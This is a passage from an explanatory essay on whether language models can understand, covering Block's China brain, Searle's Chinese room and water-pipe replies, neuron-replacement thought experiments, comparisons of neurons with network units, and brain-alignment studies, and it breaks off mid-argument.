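Functionalism is the view that what makes something a mental state is what it does in a system, whatever the system consists of. In the simplest version, a table describes the whole mind. For each internal state and each input, the table gives an output and the next state. Block illustrates this with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents):

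| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nickel** | No output; go to state 2 | Coke; go to state 1 |
| **Dime** | Coke; stay in state 1 | Coke and a nickel; go to state 1 |

Being in State 2 amounts to having already received five cents, but the table doesn't specify what either state is made of. Four people could do the machine's job by taking one square of the table each. One of them would hand over a Coke and a nickel whenever a sign read "State 2" and a dime arrived, and would otherwise do nothing. Functionalists claim that a vastly larger table of this sort describes a person, though none of them thinks that a Coke machine wants coins.

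Block imagines the people of China, then about a billion, running your table for an hour. Satellites display the current state, and radios connect the citizens to an artificial body. Each citizen acts only when one particular state and one particular input occur together. The body would respond as you would to whatever happened. According to this version of functionalism, the system would have your mental states, including your pains. Block doubts that it would have any mental states, and he especially doubts that there would be anything it is like to be this system.

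Retellings often give each citizen the job of one neuron, but Block gives each citizen one square of the table. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. The Churchlands calculated that a crowd with a person for each neuron and a child running along each connection would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. A table needs far more, because it has a square for every *combination* of state and input. A hundred million signals that can each be on or off have about 10 to the power of 30 million combinations. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan 1987) reports that the Churchlands argued that Block's system would need at least that many people, and that nobody has reliable intuitions about a crowd of that size. Block can answer that his argument requires only a possible system, even if it is impractical. But people who find the story absurd are usually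 picturing a billion citizens with radios, which may be far too few to run the system.

Block concedes that intuitions like this one are fallible. He says that no physical mechanism seems a plausible seat of experience, "least of all a brain". However, we know from our own case that brains have experiences, and we don't know this about crowds. We can also explain the artificial body's scream without assuming any pain, because its builders designed it to imitate a human.

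Block denies that the crowd seems mindless only because its parts have minds of their own. He imagines tiny people who build spaceships the size of electrons and protons and fly them so that the ships make up what look like ordinary oxygen and carbon. Colonists who eat and breathe this matter for a few years come to consist mostly of tiny people in spaceships. Block sees no reason why the colonists should stop thinking or feeling pain.

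Block's doubts about the nation of China apply less clearly to understanding. Someone can scream without being in pain, but it is harder to say what would be fake about answering an hour of unexpected questions about physics as well as a physicist. On an ability-based account, a nation that carried out a physicist's machine table would understand physics for that hour. People who think meaning depends on history would dispute whether it understood some of its words. Block points out that a cell-for-cell duplicate of you, made a moment ago, would not remember your childhood, because it never had one. It might not even have beliefs about water if nothing had ever connected it with water. He sets such states aside and argues about the others, chiefly sensations.

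### The brain simulator reply

Searle's water pipes, by contrast, are about understanding. He introduced them in 1980 to answer the brain simulator reply, which he had heard at Berkeley and M.I.T. Its supporters imagine a Chinese speaker reading a story and answering questions about it, and a program that simulates each firing at the synapses (the junctions between neurons) in the speaker's brain. They ask how we can say that the speaker understands the story if we deny that the computer does.

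Searle finds this an odd thing for supporters of strong AI to say, since he thought their whole idea was that we can understand the mind without studying the brain. He then replaces the computer with a man who operates a set of water pipes and valves. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up in an English rule book which taps to turn, and the correct Chinese answers come out at the other end. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that it would be absurd to say the two together do. He thinks the simulation copies "the wrong things about the brain" because it reproduces the pattern of neurons firing but leaves out the brain's causal powers, meaning its ability to produce mental states that are about something.

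The man's ignorance matters even less here than in the original room, because he only turns taps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the argument now depends on the feeling that waterworks do not understand, which is Leibniz's intuition about the mill. Searle adds that the man could run the whole system of pipes in his imagination, but this again assumes that no part of a person can understand something that the person doesn't. He also says the pipes show that having the right pattern is not enough to have the right causal powers, though they show this only if we already know that the pipes don't understand.

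The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that Searle's reasoning would also show that brains don't understand Chinese, because a brain works by changing the concentrations of neurotransmitters and by other processes that mean nothing in themselves.

### Searle's own account of emergence

Searle treats brains and pipes differently because he thinks brains cause consciousness. In a passage that Robinson (2023) quotes in *Searle and Subjectivity*, he calls consciousness an emergent property of the brain in an "utterly harmless sense", the sense in which water is liquid although no single molecule is. Searle's *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990) gives the example of some kinds of thirst, which arise when angiotensin II, a small protein-like molecule, makes certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire.

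*The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) presents consciousness and the "aboutness" of thoughts as biological features of an entirely physical world. Searle distinguishes two kinds of emergence. A feature is "emergent1" if we need the causal interactions among a system's parts to explain it. Liquidity and solidity are emergent1, but the weight of a stone is not, because it is just the sum of the weights of its parts. A feature is "emergent2" if it is emergent1 and also has causal powers that those interactions cannot explain. Searle holds that consciousness is emergent1, and he could think of nothing that is emergent2.

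Emergence2 is close to the version of strong emergence that Bedau found uncomfortably like magic. Emergence1 is not quite the same as weak emergence, because a system's parts can cause a feature that nobody could deduce from them. McGinn, in *Searle on Mind and Brain*, accepts that the mind is an aspect of the brain but doubts Searle's claim that it is related to neurons as liquidity is to water molecules. Once we know that water molecules slide past one another, we can see why water pours, but nobody can yet explain in a similar way how neurons produce the taste of coffee. Like the worry about strong emergence, this doubt mainly concerns experience.

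Searle can accept that minds emerge from brains and still deny that running a program guarantees a mind. In his view brains cause minds, so anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's. Similarly, an electric engine needs at least as much power as a petrol engine to move a car as fast, though it may produce that power differently. But a program specifies only a series of steps, not the material that carries them out. Searle says one could build a computer from old beer cans, wires and windmills. If the program doesn't determine which physical causes are at work, it can't guarantee that the ones needed for a mind are present.

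Searle's conclusion is narrower than many readers suppose. When the Churchlands suggested that a large enough gymnasium of people might have mental features that none of the individuals had, he answered that this was "of course, a possibility" but had nothing to do with computation. He therefore accepts that a system, even a crowd, could understand although none of its parts does. This fits badly with his 1980 statement that stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes are "the wrong kind of stuff". In the same article he compared the question of which materials can support a mind to the question of whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll, which chemists would settle by experiment rather than imagination.

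Searle extends his point about the simulated storm to biology. A computer model of digestion will not digest a pizza, and a model of lactation will not produce milk. This comparison assumes that understanding is a physical product like milk, but it might be more like an accountant's correct total, which you can use even if the accountant is simulated. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn complained that Searle treated the aboutness of thoughts as a substance that the brain secretes.

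The Churchlands asked which of the brain's powers a machine would need in order to think. It would not need all of them, just as an aeroplane does not need to lay eggs to fly. The Churchlands cited an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea that Carver Mead's group at the California Institute of Technology had built out of silicon. The chips contained no neurochemicals, but they responded to real light and sound with outputs very similar to those of the organs they copied. The Churchlands did not say that the artificial retina could see, because it had no brain to send its signals to. But the chips showed that some of the nervous system's work does not depend on its chemistry.

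### The luminous room

To show how an argument like Searle's can mislead people, the Churchlands constructed a parallel one. They imagined an objection to James Clerk Maxwell's suggestion in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves cannot constitute luminance or guarantee it.
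4. Therefore electricity and magnetism cannot constitute light or guarantee it.

To support the third step, the objector describes a man who waves a magnet up and down in a dark room. If Maxwell is right, the magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be full of light, but it is pitch-black.

The magnet does produce waves, but they are too long to see. Moving it up and down once a second makes waves about 300,000 kilometres long, whereas the waves of visible light are less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. To produce visible light, the man would have to move the magnet about 10¹⁵ times faster. The objector had no way to know this, and the Churchlands think Searle is similarly ignorant about meaning. They agree with him that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but they deny that his story shows symbol manipulation could never amount to understanding.

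The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested that Searle had slowed thought down until we no longer recognise it as thought, just as the man with the magnet slows the waves until we no longer see them as light. Block had already considered whether slowness matters, imagining beings who seem almost lifeless to us until we watch them in time-lapse films and see that they are in conversation. If such beings could think, the slowness of a brain made of pipes would not show that it understood nothing.

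Searle rejects the comparison with light because electromagnetic waves have physical effects of their own, whereas symbols, considered only as symbols, have no physical properties. Chalmers parodied this kind of argument by reasoning that recipes are only syntax, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. A running program, unlike one sitting on a shelf, consists of physical changes that cause one another. Searle can still reply that the same program could run on very different physical causes. The remaining dispute is over whether understanding depends only on how the causes are arranged or also on what they are made of.

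The luminous room argument is better as a reply to the claim that a brain made of water pipes couldn't understand anything than as evidence that it could. Maxwell had a detailed, testable theory of electromagnetic waves, but there is no comparable theory of how neurons produce understanding.

Other stories cast doubt on the same intuition by applying it to brains. Cole's conscious neurons, described earlier, find it hard to believe that together they produce someone who speaks English. Pinker cites a science fiction story in which aliens discover that human heads are full of meat and refuse to believe that humans can think. We can tell that the neurons and the aliens are wrong only because we know from our own case what brains can do, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about a system of pipes.

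### Replacing neurons one by one

A brain made of pipes is very unlike a living one, but a series of small steps may lead from one kind of brain to another. In 1980 Pylyshyn imagined chips replacing more and more of your neurons. Each chip responds to incoming signals exactly as the old neuron did, so the rest of your brain and your speech carry on as before. Pylyshyn suggested that if Searle were right about causal powers, you would keep talking as you do now "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it".

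The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines this story with the Chinese room. Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one at a time, and surgeons replace them with artificial ones. Searle operates these by radio from his room, turning valves and switches according to a program, without knowing what they are for. Otto behaves as he always has. If he stops understanding English at some point, when does it happen, and would he notice?

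Searle doesn't have to name a particular neuron, because Otto's understanding might fade gradually, just as a man can go bald without the loss of any single hair making him bald. Chalmers, whose concern is consciousness, argues that gradual fading would also be very strange, because halfway through, the patient would have only faint experiences but would sincerely report that colours were as bright as ever. Chalmers also imagines switching a person back and forth between neurons and silicon. If only the neurons supported experience, or if the silicon supported a different kind, the person's experience would change at every switch, but they could never notice.

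In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle replied to the replacement story with three possible results. The patient's mental life might continue unchanged. It might shrink while the behaviour stayed the same, so that a patient who was going blind would want to cry out but would hear their own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Or it might continue while the behaviour stopped, leaving the patient conscious but paralysed. Searle thought we cannot tell in advance which would happen, and he used the cases to argue that either behaviour or mental life can exist without the other.

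His blind patient is hard to reconcile with his own view that brain processes cause thoughts. If each chip does what the old neuron did, the patient's brain has the same pattern of activity as the brain of someone who sees the red object and feels no alarm. The thought "I am going blind" would have to come from the material of the chips, although that material made no difference to any signal. The paralysed patient would only show that the chips were not exact replacements.

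If understanding is an ability to use words and connect facts, the chips preserve it by assumption. Only someone who thinks understanding requires something more, such as consciousness, has reason to wonder whether it survives. The loss of consciousness in this sense would be hard to detect, because the person would behave the same without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that evolution could not have selected for it, because predators and mates could not have told the difference. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness can reply that evolution worked only with living cells, in which the ability and consciousness may always occur together.

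The replacement argument is about a copy of a working human brain. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that a language model understands anything, because nobody makes a language model by copying a brain's neurons and connections.

### The case for living matter

Searle never claimed that only living things can think. The neuroscientist Anil Seth comes closer to that view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), though his subject is consciousness. Seth argues that people expect intelligent machines to be conscious partly because humans are both intelligent and conscious, but that one could exist without the other. He also challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness. A computer's program can be separated from the machine that runs it, but there is no sharp line between a brain's activity and its tissue, because the activity constantly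 changes the tissue. Seth thinks the brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive by predicting and regulating its internal condition, and that conscious experience grows out of this task. He considers consciousness unlikely in current kinds of AI but more plausible in machines that are more like brains or living things.

This gives a more definite answer than Searle's to the question of which causal powers matter. It also gives Seth a reply to the replacement argument. Neurons are living cells that have to feed themselves and get rid of waste, and these processes affect how they fire. A chip that behaved exactly like a neuron might need something like a metabolism, so the first replacement may be impossible.

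Functionalists can accept that exact replacements would be hard to make and still deny that life is essential. The philosopher Margaret Boden argued against Searle in 1988 that the information carried by the brain's chemistry matters for psychology, rather than the chemistry itself. On that view, a replacement only has to preserve the features of a neuron that affect how the brain handles information. Seth's evidence that consciousness in animals is connected to staying alive comes entirely from creatures that evolved to stay alive, so it cannot show by itself that the connection holds everywhere. Seth can reply that these are the only conscious creatures anyone knows of, and that functionalists are also guessing when they go beyond them.

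Even if Seth is right, a machine without consciousness might still understand, unless understanding requires consciousness. Searle came to hold something like that view. By 2010 he was summarising the Chinese room as a demonstration about consciousness and aboutness, although the original argument was about understanding and does not directly support the new summary. One reason to doubt that understanding requires consciousness is that we say toddlers and dogs understand some words, and it is not obvious that we are also making a claim about their hidden experiences.

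The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state is genuinely about something only if it has the right history of natural selection or learning, whatever it is made of. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of you. The copy would talk just as you do, but according to Dretske it would have no beliefs, because it has never learned anything. An artificial system that acquired its states by learning could apparently have beliefs.

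## The human brain and how far neurons resemble network units

The emergence argument needs only one example of a whole that understands although its parts do not, so it would hold even if neurons were nothing like the units of a language model. But the less neurons and units have in common, the less we can infer from the brain about what a network of units could do. Neurons might do something that understanding requires and that no number of units could replicate. Or each neuron might just do more than a unit does, in which case a network could compensate with more units.

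### From nerve cells to connectionism

Artificial units began as models of neurons. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) traces them to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 described the nervous system as a network of simple logical elements. Each element is either on or off, and it turns on when enough of its inputs are on. An element with two inputs computes "and" if it needs both to be on, and "or" if it needs only one. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of these elements could compute every logical function.

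Some functions are beyond a single element. "Exclusive or" is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose that one unit could compute it by turning on whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. Its weights would have to meet four conditions:

| Inputs that are on | Unit should be | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Off | b ≤ 0 |
| Only the first | On | w₁ + b > 0 |
| Only the second | On | w₂ + b > 0 |
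| Both | Off | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be above zero, which contradicts the fourth condition. Several units can often compute a function that one unit cannot, and three are enough for this one. The first computes "or", the second computes "and", and the third turns on when the first is on and the second is off.

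The networks of 1943 did not learn. In the late 1940s the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that brains learn by changing the connections between neurons, and his idea influenced Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 and Hopfield's memory network of 1982. Later in the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists known as connectionists, notably David Rumelhart and James McClelland, used networks with several layers to model human memory, perception and language. They popularised backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Language models still learn this way. The connectionists knew that their units left out most of the biology, but they were betting that the general style of computation mattered more, with many simple elements working at once and knowledge stored in the connections.

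Havlík writes that biological and artificial neurons both perform "essentially simple operations", a weighted sum followed by a threshold. He adds in a footnote that real neurons are often rhythmically active by themselves and drive other neurons, which the artificial version leaves out. Studies of single cells suggest that the weighted sum is also too simple.

### One neuron as a deep network

A neuron in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, receives thousands of inputs through synapses spread over its branching fibres, or dendrites. When the voltage in the cell body rises high enough, the neuron sends a brief pulse, or spike, to other cells. A single network unit would be a fair model of a neuron if dendrites only added up their inputs, but neighbouring inputs on the same branch can have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects. One reason is the NMDA receptor,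 a protein at many synapses that lets through more current when the voltage around it is already raised.

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) asked how large an artificial network has to be to imitate a single neuron. They fed random patterns of input to a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, then trained artificial networks to predict the simulated cell's voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond, from the same inputs.

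They first tried the method on a much cruder model neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires at a threshold. One unit was enough to imitate it, provided that the unit received the last 80 milliseconds of input. The realistic cell was far harder to imitate, and networks that connected every unit to every unit in the next layer failed, however wide or deep they were. A good fit took seven layers of 128 units, each of which also took input from the recent past. This network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. If you picked one millisecond with a spike and one without, the network gave the one with the spike a higher probability of spiking about 99% of the time.

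*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the journal version, reports that a network needs five to eight layers to imitate a simulated cortical neuron. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the team's brain research centre at the Hebrew University, puts one cortical neuron at about 600 to 900 simple units. When the team removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a single layer of 128 units could imitate it, so most of the extra depth came from how inputs interact in the dendrites.

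Although a neuron is certainly much more than a unit, the network that successfully imitated one in this study consisted entirely of units. This suggests that dendrites mainly change how many units a network needs, though people sometimes cite the study to show how far artificial networks fall short of brains. If each of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons needed 900 units, a copy would need about 9 × 10¹³. That is probably an overestimate, because most neurons are smaller and simpler than this one. The result is limited because the cell was itself a simulation, so the network could not pick up anything the simulation left out. The test also covered only a neuron's responses over a few seconds, not how it changes as an animal learns.

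There is also no fixed number of network units that equals one neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their network an upper bound, since their training might have missed a smaller one. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) designed a unit with several internal memories that fade at different speeds, and used it to imitate the same simulated cell. The earlier seven-layer network had around 10 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The new unit predicted spikes with similar accuracy using about 53,000, and a version with branches like a dendrite's needed only 8,000. The original network seems to have needed much of its size because its structure was poorly suited to imitating the cell.

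Richer units might also make better language models. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, trained networks of these units to predict the next character in Wikipedia articles. For a fixed number of parameters, the best networks struck a balance between the number of units and the complexity of each. At one size the best choice was 512 units with 15 memories each, and at four times that size it was 1,024 units with 25 memories each. The very simple units of most artificial networks may therefore use parameters inefficiently. However, these networks were far smaller than today's language models, and the experiment only compared designs with the same number of parameters, so it does not show that simple units cannot do what complex ones do.

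### Timing, chemistry, feedback, learning and energy

Dendrites are only one of the differences between a brain and a language model:

| | Brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Signals** | Spikes at particular moments | Numbers, which the model calculates for each token |
| **Chemistry** | Substances such as dopamine alter how whole groups of neurons respond | No direct counterpart |
| **Feedback** | Many connections run from later stages of processing back to earlier ones | Signals run forward through the layers during each prediction |
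| **Learning** | Connections keep changing throughout life | Weights normally stay fixed after training |
| **Energy** | About 20 watts for the whole brain | Often hundreds of watts for a single chip |

The timing of spikes carries information, but numbers can represent it too. The network that imitated the rat neuron predicted spikes to the millisecond, although its units produced no spikes. In a smaller test, Beniaguev and colleagues used just four units to imitate one dendritic branch with nine synapses. One of the four responded most strongly when the inputs arrived in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. A unit that only adds can therefore be sensitive to order if it receives a record of recent inputs. Written text has an order but no rhythm, so a system that only reads needs precise timing less than one that listens to speech.

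Dopamine and similar substances can make neurons more or less responsive to the same inputs. A simple way to imitate this is to multiply the weighted sum by a shared number g:

y = f(g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) + b)

Suppose the weighted sum is 3, b is −4, and f replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With g = 1, the total is 3 − 4 = −1, so the unit outputs 0. With g = 2, the total is 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, so the unit outputs 2. One extra number can change the behaviour of thousands of units this way, and attention already lets a language model vary how much one part of a text affects another. Real chemical signals are more complicated and act over many different timescales, but in their effect on how neurons pass signals, they look like another reason to add units. They are also involved in fear, hunger and pleasure. If nobody can fully understand the word "fear" without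 ever having been afraid, adding a multiplier will not help a model understand it, because the model lacks the feeling.

Extra layers can replace any feedback loop that runs for a limited time. For example, if a layer of units sends its output back to itself three times, four layers with identical weights can do the same calculation without a loop. A language model also has a loop of its own, since each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. But under some theories of consciousness, replacing a loop with layers makes a difference. According to integrated information theory, a system's consciousness depends on how its physical parts affect one another, and a system without loops is not conscious, even if it gives all the same answers. Someone who accepts that theory and also thinks understanding requires consciousness may therefore consider feedback essential.

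More units would not make up for fixed weights. A person can discuss a newspaper article a week after reading it, but a model with fixed weights can use the article only while the text, or notes on it, is in its input. Still, understanding something now does not seem to require the ability to remember it later. In 1953 surgeons removed much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of new events, but he could still follow a conversation and reply sensibly. He relied on what he had learned before the operation and what he could keep in mind for a short time. A trained language model is in a somewhat similar position. Lasting changes do matter for what a system can come to understand, because a student who forgot every lesson overnight would never get far in physics.

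Krakauer and colleagues reserve the word "intelligence" for the ability to solve problems quickly, efficiently and with as little energy as possible, and they call the energy use of language models extremely inefficient. It is less clear that understanding depends on efficiency. If your brain worked exactly as it does now but used ten times as much energy, you would still understand the same sentences. But high energy use could be a symptom of something that matters. A brain with little energy to spare has to find compact ways of thinking, while a network with plenty can perhaps get by with a huge collection of special tricks. To find out whether it does, one has to look at how the network solves problems, because its energy use would be high either way.

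### Predicting brain activity from a language model

Even if neurons and units differ, whole networks of them might process language similarly. To test this, researchers give a person and a language model the same text and record the person's brain activity and the model's internal activations. They then fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from a weighted sum of the activations, with separate weights for each small region of the brain. They check its predictions against brain recordings they didn't use to fit it.

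The most cited study of this kind is by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021). Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) describe it in detail and re-examine its data in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge*. Schrimpf's team compared how well 43 models predicted brain activity in three sets of recordings. These came from 10 people reading short passages in a brain scanner, five people with electrodes on their brains reading 52 sentences word by word, and five people listening to eight stories in a scanner. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, did best. In one dataset it accounted for all the variation that could be explained, given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity, and the team took this as evidence that the brain relies on prediction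 when it understands language.

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues reached a similar view using a different method in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022). They found that GPT-2's prediction confidence before a word and its surprise afterwards both corresponded to signals in the brain.

Hadidi and colleagues found a serious flaw in how Schrimpf's team had tested the predictions. The team had left out samples at random, but brain recordings drift slowly, so measurements taken close together tend to be alike whatever the person is reading. For example, a brain region might give measurements of 5.1, 5.2, 5.0 and 5.1 for the four sentences of one passage, and measurements near 2 for another passage. If researchers leave out one sentence at random, anyone who knows which passage it came from can guess its measurement from the others without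 knowing any English.

To measure the size of the problem, Hadidi and colleagues built a dummy model that contained no information about language, only about which samples were close together in time. It predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three datasets. When they instead held out whole passages, sentences or stories for testing, the dummy's score fell to zero, and GPT-2 XL's fell but stayed above zero. The link with next-word prediction largely disappeared, remaining only when the comparison included some older models that give a word the same list of numbers whatever words surround it.

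The remaining match also had simpler explanations. In the passage data, a sentence's position in its passage, its number of words, and a fixed list of numbers for each word together accounted for over 85% of what GPT-2 XL could explain. Position and word rate alone accounted for over 80% in the sentence data and nearly all of it in the story data. Adding GPT-2 XL to these simple features significantly improved predictions for only about 3% of the locations in the passage data and 5% of the electrodes. Three other language models gave similar results.

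Untrained language models predicted brain activity fairly well with random weights, which had seemed to show that their design was brain-like in itself. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found a simpler explanation in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* The first layer of such a network tends to give every token a slightly positive average value. When researchers add up the values for a whole sentence, the total therefore reflects the sentence's length, which is related to brain activity. If the average is 0.1, for example, a sentence of 5 tokens gets 0.5 and one of 20 tokens gets 2.

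These corrections do not discredit the whole field. Hadidi and colleagues checked 28 studies that used other recordings and found only one that left out samples at random. *Open reviews* (2025) accepts their criticism of random splitting but warns against dismissing better studies too. One of those, by Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King, found a link between next-word prediction and the match with the brain in recordings of about 100 people. Effects of word position can also be part of understanding a sentence. In the sentence data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning, and a feature that only counts words can predict this rise.

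A link with next-word prediction also might not mean that brains and models share a method. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, point out that the middle layers of a language model usually match the brain best, whereas the last layers are best at predicting the next word. Perhaps models and brains both pick out features of language that are useful for many purposes, and prediction is one way to learn them.

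More recent results are mixed. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that the match depends on training on human language and that information about position is key to it. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set much stricter conditions. A model had to beat controls such as its own activations shifted in time, reproduce the pattern of similarities between one brain and another, and pass several further tests. None of 146 cases met all the conditions. Recordings from one brain passed some of the tests when used in place of the model, so those tests can be passed, but requiring success on every test will miss weak or partial similarities.

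In a different kind of experiment, researchers change the model and measure the effect. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to match brain recordings less closely, with the aim of preserving their ability to predict text. They did worse on tests of linguistic skill than comparison models that kept the match. Models given extra training to increase the match did better, especially on tests of grammar and meaning. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the match involves something useful for language. They fit Antonello and Huth's suggestion just as well as the idea that brains and models work in the same way.

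*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* looked for features of stories that the brain responds to but GPT-2 XL misses. The main differences involved social and emotional intelligence and common sense about the physical world. Extra training on these subjects improved the match, so at least part of the gap came from what the model had learned rather than what its units were made of.

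A match between a language model and brain activity cannot show by itself that the model understands. The rate of words also predicts a good deal of brain activity, and counting words does not require understanding a story. A poor match would not show a lack of understanding either, because another system might understand the same things through different processes. The comparisons matter most if understanding consists in having the right internal representations, as model-based accounts hold. Even then, researchers would need to know which features produce the match and whether the model uses them to answer questions.

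### Learning from a sentence

Krakauer and colleagues think people have one ability that language models have not shown. A few words of explanation can, almost at once, organise a person's neural activity in a way that would otherwise take long practice. Their main evidence is an experiment that Hristos Courellis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. *The shape of our thoughts* is the experimenters' own account of it.

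The researchers recorded more than 3,000 neurons across six brain areas in 17 people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains to monitor their seizures. Patients saw pictures and had to learn whether each one required a left or a right response, and whether a correct answer paid 5 or 25 cents. The answers depended on a hidden context that sometimes switched without warning. Suppose a car means "left" and an apple means "right" in one context, and both are reversed in the other. Someone who answers "left" to the car and learns that this is now wrong can work out that the apple must mean "left" without trying it.

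In the sessions where patients made such inferences successfully, neurons in the hippocampus represented the context in an orderly way. As a simplified example, suppose that in the first context three neurons fire 2, 5 and 1 times a second for the car and 8, 3 and 1 times for the apple. In the second context they fire 2, 5 and 7 times a second for the car and 8, 3 and 7 times for the apple. The switch changes both patterns in the same way, so a rule learned from the car alone ("the third neuron fires more than four times a second in the second context") also works for the apple. The researchers did not find this arrangement in the other areas they recorded.

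In some sessions the patients worked out the answers themselves, and in others the researchers explained the rules. Either approach could lead to the orderly arrangement. Earlier work had found a similar arrangement in monkeys, but only after extensive training. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that instruction produced it in people within minutes, and that this "has yet to be demonstrated in an LLM".

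This would be hard to defend as a claim about behaviour. If you invent a card game, describe its rules in a paragraph and ask a current language model to play, it will usually follow them straight away. Krakauer and colleagues themselves mention research that attributes some of the surprising abilities of larger models to their skill at using examples in a prompt and to extra training in following instructions.

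Their claim, however, is about what happens inside. The human experiment measured how neurons fired, not whether synapses changed. The counterpart of firing in a language model is its activations, which change when it reads a prompt even though its weights don't. Through attention, the numbers that stand for "car" depend on the instructions that came before it. It is not yet known whether instructions arrange a model's activations in the same orderly way. Correct answers alone can't settle this, because a model could look up each combination of picture and context in its instructions as a separate fact. A closer test would give the model the rules in a prompt, use one picture to reveal that the context had switched, and check whether its activations for all the other pictures had shifted in the same direction.

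The experiment is good evidence that people can reorganise their neural activity by understanding a sentence, but weaker evidence that understanding language requires this particular arrangement of activity. The researchers found the arrangement only in the hippocampus, and Molaison could still follow a conversation after losing much of his hippocampus.

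## The claim that a language model only predicts the next word

Many people see no need to compare language models with brains, because they think everyone already knows that a language model only predicts the next word. They conclude that it does not understand words. In a 2026 note on Substack, Jim Stewartson describes language models as databases "queried through matrix multiplication to predict tokens" and calls the idea that they are intelligent "utterly absurd". The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *Theory of the World, Theory of Mind, and Media Incentives*, says that ChatGPT only makes educated inferences from its training data and that "It can't know". He objects, as Leibniz's visitor to the mill did, that there is no place inside it where a conclusion could arise.

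Arguments like these have a simple form:

1. A language model only predicts the next token.
2. Therefore it does not understand anything.

To conclude from this claim that a language model understands nothing, one must also assume that nothing that only predicts the next token understands anything. People rarely state this premise, and whether it is plausible depends on what "only" means. If it means that everything the model does can be described as a step towards predicting a token, the model might still understand, because understanding might be part of how it makes the prediction. If it means that no other description of the model is true, the argument assumes from the start that the model doesn't understand, which is what it was supposed to prove.

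### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this reasoning the redescription fallacy, which is the mistake of inferring that a system lacks a mental capacity merely because its workings can be described in simpler, non-mental terms. A piano can produce harmony even though it is a collection of hammers that strike strings, and brain activity can amount to thinking even though it is a collection of neural firings. Millière and Buckner argue that the inference also requires evidence that a system of hammers, firings or token predictions could not have the capacity in question.

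A general premise such as "nothing that works entirely by simple, non-mental steps understands anything" would complete the argument, but it would also imply that people understand nothing. A neuron fires when sodium ions rush in through its membrane and recovers as potassium ions flow out, and no step in this process is mental. Kurzweil made the same point about neurotransmitters in his reply to Searle. A narrower premise about token prediction would not apply to brains, but the two sides disagree about that premise, so it needs its own evidence.

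Most scientists think that minds are physical machinery. Sripada (2026), in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, points out that they came to believe this while knowing very little about how the machinery produces conversation or reasoning. That may be why calling a language model "just" a mechanism sounds more convincing than saying the same of a brain. Anyone can look up the model's arithmetic and see no understanding in it, but nobody has an equally complete description of what happens in a brain.

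### When a low-level description does settle the matter

Some low-level descriptions of a system do rule out an ability. For example, a system of any size that only multiplied matrices could not compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix gives a new list in which each number is a weighted sum of the old ones. With two inputs, that sum is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. For it to be 1 when only one input is 1, both weights must be 1, but then it is 2 when both inputs are 1, where "exclusive or" requires 0. Extra layers would not help, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, just as multiplying by 3 and then by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6.

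Language models avoid this limit because they do more than multiply matrices. Between multiplications, their units apply a function f, which might replace negative numbers with zero. With that function,

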